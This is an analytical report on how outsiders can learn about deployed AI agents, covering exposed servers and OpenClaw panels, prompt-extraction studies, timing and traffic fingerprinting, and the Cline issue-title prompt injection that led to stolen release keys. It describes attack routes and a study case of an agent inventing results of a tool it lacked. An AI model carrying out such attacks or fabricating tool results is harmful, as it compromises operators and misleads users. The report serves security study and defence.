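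Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities through the tests, checked them by hand, and reported them to the developers. One server inserted visitors' search terms directly into a database query, so a visitor could rewrite the query. Another fetched any web address a visitor supplied. When Padilla supplied the address of an internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to contact the service. Padilla retrieved no credentials. At the time of writing, 19 of the 68 reports were public and the rest were under embargo to give developers time to fix the flaws.

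Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers' experiments, temporary previews and automated test runs. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 servers, and Padilla's totals imply that at least 151 of them appeared in neither of the last two runs. Some of these disappearances may be measurement error, since a server that was briefly offline counts as gone.

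An attacker working from last week's list would waste a lot of effort, but the most dangerous servers seem to last longer. Only nine of the 41 that Padilla rated critical disappeared between the third and fourth runs, about half the overall rate. The sample is small, but Padilla plausibly suggests that these servers may last longer because people depend on them for their work.

### Registry entries that change silently

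A registry entry can also go out of date or start to refer to something else. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, where the server's identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination changed.

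The registry describes whole servers, with descriptions such as "searches a shop's orders". It doesn't record individual tools or their descriptions, so a developer can change what a tool does without the change appearing there. To learn the current tools, an outsider has to connect to the server or read its code.

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of it comes from the 36.4% of servers whose developers rewrote the description, and a corrected typo may count as much as a change of purpose. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their network address to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations and doesn't claim that any were malicious. But an agent that already uses such a server isn't notified of the move, and neither the agent nor the registry can tell a migration from a takeover.

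The change history may also help an outsider pick targets. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. However, only 56% of the Kraishan scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were real, and the study can't show a causal link between silent changes and weaknesses. Kraishan attributes both to careless maintenance. If so, anyone can get a rough idea of how well a developer maintains a server from its change history, without reading its code.

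An agent might obey instructions hidden in tool descriptions when it reads a server's list of tools. Kraishan found no such instructions in the code of 14,353 servers, but Padilla's software flagged signs of tampering or hidden instructions in 47 of 414 live servers. They searched for different patterns, and Padilla warns that such automated counts are only estimates. Obvious hidden instructions are probably rare, but neither study could rule out disguised ones.

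### OpenClaw: one product, many counts

Even a single product, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw, is hard to count. People install it themselves and connect it to services such as email, calendars and chat apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, originally called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and then OpenClaw within a few days in late January 2026.

By default, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a panel on the public internet is usually there because someone changed or worked around a setting. Cruz describes users who want to reach the agent from anywhere, open it to outside connections and get an error message. Some then install a relay program on the same machine, which makes every visitor look local to OpenClaw and can leave the panel open without a login. Others switch off one of the security checks, after which OpenClaw still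 requires a password or token, but Cruz found that it accepted a single letter.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 instances on 31 January. The security company SecurityScorecard gave two much higher figures: 40,214, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and more than 135,000, reported by Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. CyberDesserts (2026) used Censys data for a count at the end of March in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. The latest figure is from Censys data for July, which Sabin (2026) reported in October in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

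| Date in 2026 | Count | Source | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control panels with either of the two older names in the page title |
| 3 February | About 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Control panels with any of the three names in the title, on any port |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | All the different instances seen in daily scans of the default port |
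| February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, at 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | Internet-facing instances |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Live instances on four ports |
| July | Over 54,000 | Sabin | Exposed control panels |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. Counting addresses gives a lower total than counting instances, because several instances can share one address. Cruz's figure is cumulative over almost two weeks, so it includes instances that had disappeared by the end. According to CyberDesserts, a search for software that displays its own name can return a thousandth as many results as one that matches a fuller fingerprint.

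CyberDesserts takes the drop in exposure from 135,000 to 63,070, about 53% in six weeks, as evidence that operators responded to security warnings. This is a weak comparison because the two figures come from different companies. Censys's figures rose between January and March, then fell slightly by July, but they aren't strictly comparable either. The January search left out panels that already had the name OpenClaw, and the March search covered only four ports, although more than half of the instances in Hunt.io's February sample were on ports other than the default. Tens of thousands of panels were clearly reachable from February to July, but whether the number halved is unknown.

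A single company's counts can also change when it revises its methods or categories. In a preview of its annual report, Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 addresses with any of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. According to Hinton and Sabin, the final report counted 267,915 systems running 44 products, up from 164,088. The totals differ by about a tenth, but growth over the nine months is almost the same, at 61% and 63%. Growth rates from one source are probably more reliable than any of the totals.

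The count could fall without the agents becoming safer. CyberDesserts notes that closing the port removes an agent from the scan results without reducing its permissions. A company that scans only its own registered addresses will also miss an agent that has access to work systems but runs on an employee's personal cloud account.

### Control panels that gave access to credentials

According to Censys, most of the OpenClaw panels it found in January required a token to view or use. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) reports that on 25 January a security researcher identified hundreds of exposed control panels. Through them, the researcher could read OpenClaw's configuration file, which contained credentials for various connected applications. The researcher could also type requests into the chat window and have the agent use its skills, which led to root access (full administrative control)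 inside the agent's container.

The panel gave a stranger the same controls as the owner, so the researcher needed neither a prompt injection hidden in an email nor detailed knowledge of the operator's setup. MITRE does not report how many of the hundreds of panels exposed credentials, and the case predates the release that removed the option of running OpenClaw without authentication. However, Cruz found people still installing the older versions in February, and a badly configured relay can leave newer versions open too.

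A container is closed off, so root access inside it does not automatically give control of the whole machine. However, a copied credential can keep working after the owner shuts down the agent.

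## What does an agent reveal when it is asked about itself?

Few operators leave a control panel open, but an agent that serves the public has to talk to strangers, and any of them can ask what it does. An attacker who asks is doing active reconnaissance, but the question will look much like one from a customer.

Suppose someone writes to the bicycle shop to ask where an order is. The agent asks for an order number or an email address so that it can check, which reveals that it can search customer records using either one. Someone who asks for an eighty-pound refund may learn that the agent has to pass any refund over fifty pounds to a colleague. Honest customers need both answers, and an agent that withheld them would be of little use to the shop.

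A question about what an agent can do, or whether it searches a knowledge base (a collection of documents it draws on for answers), gives the model little reason to refuse, even if the person asking is collecting the answers to plan an attack. A request for another customer's address is much easier to recognise as improper. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and operators often add their own rules.

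Some developers tell their models to volunteer this kind of information. Anthropic's published system prompt for its Claude assistant lets the model tell people about features they might want to switch on or off, including web search and code execution. Both are tools, so anyone who asks Claude about its features will learn part of its tool list.

### Akamai's test of public assistants

In 2026 the security company Akamai tested how much public chat assistants would disclose in reply to a single plain question. The assistants ran on more than 170 hosts, all from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. The researchers did not use prompt injection or try to extract system prompts or real secrets. The table shows their results.

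| Subject of the question | Replies counted as successful | What the successful replies contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Supported tasks, product areas, workflows |
| What it is not allowed to do | 40% | Forbidden categories, such as legal advice or internal systems |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether its platform takes in material from other systems, such as support tickets | 56% | 37% said yes |
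| Whether it has access to private or confidential data | 73% | None said yes |
| Whether it can act through tools or connected systems | 45% | 24% directly said yes |

A reply evidently counted as successful if it answered the question, whatever the answer was, because the question about confidential data had a 73% success rate even though every assistant denied having any. So although 45% of replies to the question about tools were successful, only 24% of those directly admitted to having tools, which is about 11% of all the replies reviewed. By the same calculation, about 21% of replies said that the platform took in outside material.

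A truthful "no" can still help an attacker avoid wasting time on a tool that doesn't exist. Some of the "yes" answers are of little use, because most people would guess that a company's support assistant can search its help pages, and many assistants list their abilities in their greeting. The tool admissions were much rarer but are more useful, because they suggest what an attacker could make the agent do.

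The wording of the question may have affected the tool figure. When Akamai asked a smaller group of assistants to list their tools, half of the replies contained a list or something like one. An assistant that can check an order's status might readily describe this as a service it offers, but answer "no" when asked about APIs and integrations.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound, since a patient attacker could ask follow-up questions and adapt them to each assistant. This is reasonable for the number of assistants that will answer, but less convincing for the amount of true information, because longer conversations can also produce more false answers. Akamai expects that custom-built assistants may be at least as exposed, but it tested only those built with specialist suppliers' products.

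In the same article, Akamai recommends its own product, Firewall for AI, for detecting such probing. It therefore has a commercial reason to treat ordinary helpfulness as the first stage of an attack. The test did not include any attempted attacks based on the answers, so it does not show how much they would have helped an attacker.

### Can an agent's account of itself be trusted?

At least some of the denials about confidential data were wrong. The researchers manually compared some assistants' denials with the tasks and tools the same assistants had described, and found that at least some could not have done their jobs without sensitive information. Akamai concludes that the model knew about the data and that its training led it to hide this. But a model may also deny having customer data because none has appeared in the conversation, even if it could fetch some with a tool. The bicycle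 shop's agent, for example, could deny having customer data and then look up any customer in the database.

A model can describe some parts of its setup more reliably than others. It usually receives the names and descriptions of its tools as text, so it can repeat them. It may have much less information about its knowledge base, because in many products separate software searches the documents and passes the model only a few relevant passages. The model also cannot directly observe whether, for example, support tickets are added to the knowledge base overnight, so its answer about this is a guess unless the text it receives includes that information.

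Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentHabit* that models have even more trouble reporting their own habits. They recorded agents working on 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 kinds of behaviour, such as when the agents asked the user questions and what they did if requirements conflicted. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each kind of behaviour, repeating it ten times with the options shuffled. On average, a model's usual answer matched its most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random choice. The best model reached 69.6% and the worst 34.8%, barely above chance. An attacker who asks an agent whether it normally checks with a person before acting should therefore put little weight on the reply.

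Agents can report using tools they do not have. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a disaster-relief task but removed the tool for checking whether supplies were available. The instructions required that check before any request. The model called no tools and made up the results. Someone who saw only its reply would have thought it had the checking tool. In another case, a model told the user that its word-counting tool was missing, then continued with the later steps. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

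Models also make mistakes about who built them. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models about their instructions, and 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of the 11 never gave the right name, whatever approach the researchers tried. The models probably made these mistakes because their training data included text from other companies' models.

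Developers can limit such errors by telling a model where its knowledge stops. One version of Claude's published prompt states that Claude's product knowledge ends at a certain point and that details may have changed. Anthropic has Claude send people to the company's website for anything else. Outsiders can also check some answers through normal use. If the bicycle shop's agent returns the correct status of an order, it must be able to look up orders, regardless of how it describes its tools.

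### Recovering the system prompt

A system prompt can reveal more about an agent than the agent's own answers do, because the operator wrote it to control what the agent does. The prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, and outsiders can often get the model to repeat or paraphrase it.

Two large studies found that most deployed applications disclose their prompts in this way. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 10,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, and obtained the instructions of 98.8% of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across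 platforms.

Many of these applications were simple chatbots. Only 1,568 of the custom GPTs called outside services. Four of the six platforms in the later study let builders add tools and workflows, but the study anonymized the platforms in its results, so readers can't tell whether those four leaked more or less than the other two.

Operators often try to prevent this by telling the model to keep its instructions secret. Yang and colleagues found such an order in about 52% of the applications that leaked. This doesn't prove that the order is useless, since many of the applications that didn't leak may also have had it. A controlled experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives better evidence. They wrote system prompts for four leading models, tried to recover them, and scored how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.72 with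 no protection and 0.68 with a plain order not to reveal the prompt. A long description of known extraction methods lowered it to 0.59. For one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the plain order made the recovered text slightly more accurate.

### How researchers check the recovered text

A model may invent text that looks like its system prompt, so Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm the text when they could find contact details. Otherwise, they repeated the same query ten times and required consistent content in at least seven replies. Two researchers then separately reviewed the record.

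Wei and colleagues also checked whether repeated attempts agreed, then ran a more demanding test. They took 50 sets of instructions that had been harder to obtain, built a copy of each GPT from them, and put the same questions to the copy and the original. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the copies' answers scored 0.81 on average against the originals', while two answers from the original to the same question scored 0.83. The copies' answers therefore differed from the originals' only slightly more than the originals' answers varied between attempts. Zenity Labs has also built a replica of a consulting firm's agent. However, Wei and colleagues took their questions from the suggestions on each GPT's welcome page. A copy of the bicycle shop's agent that lacked the fifty-pound limit could still answer questions like these perfectly, because none of them would involve a large refund.

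Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same falsehood, as the six models that never named the right developer did. Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate across their 41 models, but they counted an extraction as successful if different attempts agreed closely enough with each other. They did find that agreement correlated with accuracy when they knew the true prompt. Of the 41 recovered prompts, however, only one (2%), Grok's, was verbatim. Another 29% had detailed rules, and the remaining 68% had little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

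Some of the 41 models may not have had a hidden prompt to recover. The researchers reached them through a service for software developers, who normally write the system prompt themselves. A model with no prompt might respond to such questions with a plausible summary of its training.

The results are more informative where the real text is available. The recovered version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one its developer, xAI, had published. Among coding agents with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.87 and OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.67. The prompt recovered from a Claude Code subagent that explores files scored 0.94 against a version that others had extracted from the installed software. That recovery gave an attacker nothing that the software package didn't already contain.

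Such scores can be misleading. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false version, which tells the agent to refuse to do this, scored 97 out of 100 on one common measure because nearly all the words were the same. A version with the right meaning in different words scored 87, so an attacker who relied on the higher-scoring text would have the agent's main rule backwards.

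Li and colleagues prefer to compare whole sentences and to count how many of the prompt's key terms, such as its tools and restrictions, appear in the recovered text. In their tests on GPT-4o, an older model, the best method reached 75% similarity by sentence but recovered only 31% of the key terms. Recovery became less accurate as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and included tools, multi-step logic and safeguards. It was also less accurate when users could see only the final answer, not the model's reasoning or tool calls. Both conditions are common in working agents, so the very high rates for custom GPTs probably overstate how well outsiders can reconstruct a complex agent's instructions.

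Recovered text can contain every key term from the original prompt and still include invented details. One of the test prompts described a warehouse agent that checks stock and considers a new order when fewer than ten units remain. The recovered text had every key term, including all three tools, and the correct threshold, but it also added duties concerning supplier reliability and regulatory compliance that were not in the original.

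Researchers can avoid having to judge whether recovered text is genuine by planting a known secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) put one in the system prompts of models from a public catalogue and told each model to protect it. A large share disclosed it anyway. However, the models were playing a game and had no customers or working tools.

### What the recovered prompts contained

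All the prompts that Yang and colleagues recovered from deployed applications described the application's task and rules. Far fewer included details that would interest an attacker. Workflow information, such as how the application called its tools and with what inputs, appeared in 5.1%, or about 54 applications. Private documents from the knowledge base appeared in 4.7%, and developers' personal details, including some home addresses, in 2.9%.

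Access secrets, including keys and private service addresses, appeared in about 17 applications (1.6%). In these cases, a stranger could gain direct access to another system through a conversation. The developer of a popular travel planner had written the key for a paid map service into the prompt so the application could plan routes. Anyone who recovered the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers' warning. Many of the developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could get at the prompt.

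## What can be inferred from an agent's timing and network traffic?

An agent that reveals nothing in conversation still exposes the timing of its actions and its network traffic. Anyone can read the timestamps on its public posts, replies and commits. Fewer parties can observe its encrypted traffic, mainly its internet provider and whoever runs the local network. Any website the agent visits can also record how it behaves there.

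### Heartbeats in public timestamps

The bicycle shop's agent checks its inbox every ten minutes. Suppose it replies to a customer's emails one morning at 9.03, 9.23, 10.13 and 10.43. The gaps are 20, 50 and 30 minutes, all multiples of ten. Without seeing the agent's configuration, the customer could guess that it runs on a ten-minute timer and will next check its inbox at about 10.53.

Most timestamps are less regular than this. A common summary is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between timestamps divided by the mean interval. A CoV of 0 means all the intervals are equal. Because the CoV is a ratio, it can be used to compare a ten-minute schedule with a four-hour one. The table compares two series that both average four hours.

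| Intervals between posts (hours) | Differences from the mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0 | −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 12, 0.3, 3.5 | −3.8, 8, −3.7, −0.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference. In the second series the squared differences average 23.1, so the standard deviation is 4.8. Dividing that by the mean of 4 gives a CoV of 1.2.

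The first series almost certainly comes from a timer. The second might come from a person who prompts the agent now and then, but a program that works in bursts could produce it too.

### Li's study of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It drew worldwide attention when its agents, most of which ran on OpenClaw, appeared to claim consciousness and start a religion. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used timing to estimate how many agents posted on their own schedules and how many posted when people told them to.

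Li collected 226,938 posts made over 14 days. Li left comments out of the calculation because an agent can reply to a mention without waiting for its heartbeat, and included only the 9,838 of 55,932 authors who had at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

Li used a shutdown of Moltbook to check these labels. The platform went offline after security researchers found that its database was open to anyone. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. Moltbook also reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-influenced agents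 returned first and that the labels therefore capture a real difference.

The result doesn't show that people were prompting those agents' posts, because an owner who reconnects an agent within an hour is evidently paying attention but may then leave it to post by itself. The 36.9% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the main results.

A bigger problem is that the shutdown raises the CoV. An agent with ten intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, when the site was down, has a CoV of about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced even if nobody had prompted it. Li does not describe removing this gap. Leaving it in would make agents that posted both before and after the shutdown look more irregular than they were, without affecting agents that posted only on one side of it.

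Another of Li's results suggests this happened. When Li used only posts from the days after the restart, which leaves out the gap, 47.9% of authors looked autonomous, the highest share in any period. Li attributes this to heartbeat agents resuming first because they needed no reconfiguration. That explanation contradicts both the token reset and the claim that human-influenced agents returned first.

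Li acknowledges having no agents of known status to test the method on. The other evidence doesn't help much, since timing was unrelated to how promotional an agent's posts were or to what kind of account its owner had.

Timing gave clearer evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script, although the comments varied enough to leave some doubt. An attacker could use similar timing evidence to guess which agents share an operator and may therefore share a weakness.

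### Thirty minutes or four hours?

Li's method assumes that Moltbook agents woke at intervals of four hours or more. But Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that OpenClaw's heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default. They found that the figures differ mainly because Moltbook changed its published instruction files, which its agents fetch and follow. Archived copies show that on 5 February the recommended interval went from four hours to 30 minutes.

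The change came in the middle of Li's 14 days. An agent that followed each version exactly could have ten four-hour intervals followed by ten half-hour ones. Its CoV would be 0.78, too high for Li to label it autonomous.

The length of the heartbeat matters even if it never changes, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose it posts on each waking with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is √(1 − p).

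An agent that wakes every four hours and always posts has a CoV of 0. One that wakes every 30 minutes and has a one-in-eight chance of posting each time also averages a post every four hours, but its CoV is √(7/8), or about 0.94. Both are fully automatic. Under this simple model, an agent must post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to have a CoV below 0.5.

Li's 15.3% therefore probably leaves out many agents that ran without human prompting. The model can't explain scores above 1, but the shutdown and bursts of activity can. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their 40-day study and found that 99 had irregular timing, with a CoV well above 0.7. Yet their median intervals were under four minutes, and the busiest agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person could have prompted these actions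 one by one. The comparison with Li is inexact because this analysis included comments.

An agent that runs on a known schedule can still leave gaps in its public record. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and scheduled each to wake every 20 minutes. An uninterrupted week would have given 504 sessions per agent, but they report about 400. Some sessions produced no visible activity because the agent had reached the platform's rate limit or failed the arithmetic puzzle that Moltbook requires before it publishes a post. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency.

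An outsider who sees activity at regular intervals can be fairly confident that a timer triggers it. They can infer very little from irregular timing, which does not establish that a person is involved.

### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what an agent sends and receives, but not how much or when. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) show how the size and timing of traffic can reveal what an agent is doing. Creating an image produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst as the agent retrieves pages and another as it summarises them, whereas plain conversation produces a fairly even flow.

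Researchers had already used similar patterns against ordinary chat assistants. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an attack that used the lengths of encrypted pieces of text to reconstruct 27% of the assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to agents with a system called AgentPrint. An observer between the user and the agent records only the number and size of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) in each slice of time. A neural network trained on these records distinguished five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines how often the system's identifications are right with what share of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

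The 0.866 score comes from a closed-world test, in which all the traffic came from agents the system was trained to recognise. When the researchers added unfamiliar agents, the typical score stayed above 0.80. However, they had written the prompts to trigger each agent's main functions. They note that an email-writing agent might answer a casual health question without using its special functions, leaving nothing distinctive in the traffic. Identification would probably be less accurate with real users' mix of requests.

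Zhang and colleagues also used AgentPrint to guess a user's occupational group, out of 12 broad groups, from the set of agents the person used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time.

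An observer could instead watch the connection between an agent and its model, which for the bicycle shop runs from its cloud environment to the model's provider. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. The table shows their main results.

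| What the observer tries to infer | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent, from the reply alone | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents is doing | 85–86% | 10% |
| The team's task, from one agent's traffic | 66.5–78% | 10% |

The abstract gives higher figures for the first three, including 97.7% for identifying the model, which *Detecting Shadow AI* repeats. The patterns are specific enough that the system rarely confused the two models, out of ten, that shared a base and differed only in later training. An operator therefore can't rely on a shared base model to disguise a customised version.

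These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers ran fairly small open models on their own server and captured the traffic there, so the data did not cross a busy public network. They also assumed that the observer knew where each exchange began and ended and had labelled examples of every possible answer. All the agents in the team experiments used the same small model. When the researchers trained the system on teams whose agents communicated directly and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An attacker who doesn't know how an operator has organised its agents would face a similar difficulty.

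Rewording prompts without changing their meaning made the traffic harder to recognise but not anonymous, reducing the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%.

### Websites that recognise visiting agents

An agent connects directly to the websites it visits, so their operators can observe it without intercepting traffic. They can see the timing of each request, the technical details the browser sends, and what the agent does on the page.

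In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site to see whether these traces identify particular agents. They sent six agents through it 30 times each: the open-source AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the agents offered by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For comparison, they recorded 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

| Information used | Accuracy over a full visit |
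|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Details of the encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Browser headers | 82.0% |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | 100% |
| All of these together | 100% |

The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical connections and headers, so the system could only tell them apart reliably by their behaviour on the page. Other agents stood out more. For example, Skyvern filled in forms without any keystrokes, and 89% of Browser Use's requests contained combinations of headers that the researchers say a real browser would never send.

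Classification by timing worked better for most agents than for people, for whom the F1 score was only 0.542. This is another reason to doubt that timing alone can show whether a person is behind an account.

The perfect score may not carry over to other settings. The system learned from other runs on the same site, where every agent received the same instructions and visited the same pages in the same order, except that four of the six skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The system could have used this difference to tell agents apart, because its inputs included the record of pages visited, and a similar clue might not exist on another website. The researchers also did not test new versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to decline as products change.

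Recognition is also much less reliable at the start of a visit. After three requests, the combined system had an F1 score of just over 0.6, and timing alone scored about 0.3. A site that wanted to treat an agent differently would often have to let it view a few pages before it could recognize it.

### What an attacker could gain

Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have each shown, under controlled conditions, that an outsider can work out which agent product is in use. An eavesdropper may already know the model's provider from the address the agent connects to, so the fingerprint is useful mainly for telling apart agents that share a provider. A malicious website could gain more from it than an eavesdropper. Kang and colleagues suggest that site owners identify agents to withhold content from them. An attacker could use the same method to show a prompt injection only to agents,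 or only to a product known to be vulnerable to it, while showing human visitors an ordinary page. This is plausible, but Kang and colleagues did not test an attack.

The evidence that outsiders can tell when an agent reads new input is weaker. A steady rhythm of posts reveals a timer, but none of these studies predicted when an agent would next wake and checked the prediction against its logs. The benefit to an attacker also depends on how long the malicious text stays up. An email to the bicycle shop waits in the inbox until the agent reads it, so knowing the heartbeat saves the sender at most ten minutes. The schedule would be more useful on a forum where moderators quickly delete suspicious posts, since an attacker could post just before the agent was due to look.

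Text that an agent reads on a timer may greatly affect its behavior. When Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat file around 1 March, the number of posts on the platform fell by 48% within days. Moltbook could cause this drop because it controlled a file that agents had instructions to obey. Someone who knew the schedule but couldn't change the file could not have influenced the agents in this way.

Timing might plausibly reveal when nobody is watching an agent. If its irregular activity stops every night while its scheduled posts continue, its owner may be asleep, but the owner may have automatic alerts or a colleague in another time zone. If an agent posts at the same rate all day, observers cannot tell from its timing when anyone checks its work. Operators can make such guesses harder by randomising schedules, but not if they publish the timetable, as happened with the nightly release schedule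 of Cline, a coding agent.

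## How were public workflow files used in real attacks?

Cline's nightly release schedule was in a workflow file in its public GitHub repository. Another file in the same folder set up an AI agent to answer bug reports. Anyone who read both could work out how to get the keys for releasing Cline's software through a bug report. In February 2026, an unknown person used one of those keys to publish an unauthorised version. Later that month, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven projects through weaknesses visible in their workflow files.

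### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers began using Claude to sort new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that people post on a project. The agent ran on GitHub's automation service and wrote a first response to each issue.

Security researcher Adnan Khan spotted a flaw within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that a stranger could word an issue so that the agent ran the stranger's code, then plant altered files in storage that the release job used, and collect the release keys when that job next ran. Khan reported this privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline, but got only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

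At 3.26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a stolen key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the program was identical to the previous release, but the package also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later. The release stayed up for about eight hours before Cline replaced it.

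People and automated systems downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times. The title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a separate machine, which probably overstates the number of machines because one machine can download a package repeatedly.

A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package installed it without starting its background service. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a much worse possibility, in which the attacker sends malicious code to Cline's editor extension. The extension has over five million installs and often updates automatically. This was a danger until 9 February, when Cline replaced the keys for the extension marketplaces.

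### What an outsider could learn from Cline's files

Khan's analysis drew on five public facts.

| Public fact | What the files showed | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Who could start the agent | Any GitHub user, by opening an issue | A free account was enough |
| Which tools it had | Reading and writing files, browsing the web, running shell commands | Anyone who misled the agent could run programs on its machine |
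| What text entered its prompt | The title of each issue, word for word | Where to put a prompt injection |
| Which storage it shared with the release job | The release job loaded saved files from GitHub's cache | The agent's machine offered a route to a job that held release keys |
| When the release job ran | Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC | Planted files would take effect within a day |

The first three facts were in a few lines of one file, and together they showed that any stranger could probably run code on the agent's machine. That access alone could do limited damage, because the same file let the agent read the code and write to issues on GitHub but not change the software. A reader who stopped there might have concluded that a hijacked agent could do little harm.

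The fourth fact changed this, but to learn it, an outsider had to read the release file as well as the agent's file, and know that jobs on a project's main branch share a cache even if their files don't refer to one. Cline's maintainers had access to all of this too and evidently missed it.

The schedule was probably the least useful detail to an attacker. Planted files would have stayed in place until the release job ran, and the word "nightly" in the job's name already showed roughly when that would be.

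The nightly job published test versions of the extension. Khan checked the public marketplace listings, which were outside the repository, and found that the same publisher account also released the regular version. These marketplaces tie a key to the publisher, so the nightly job's keys could also publish regular releases.

The files were also detailed enough for someone to rehearse the attack. They named the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and contained its prompt, so Khan could test the attack on a copy of the repository with a separate Anthropic account. Claude ran the test code in every attempt. An attacker could have practised the same way without sending anything to Cline's systems.

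### Did the attacker copy the researcher?

Khan's copy of the repository was public too. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account called glthub-actions had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. The account's name imitates that of GitHub's automation service, with a lower-case L in place of an i. The account's owner closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error".

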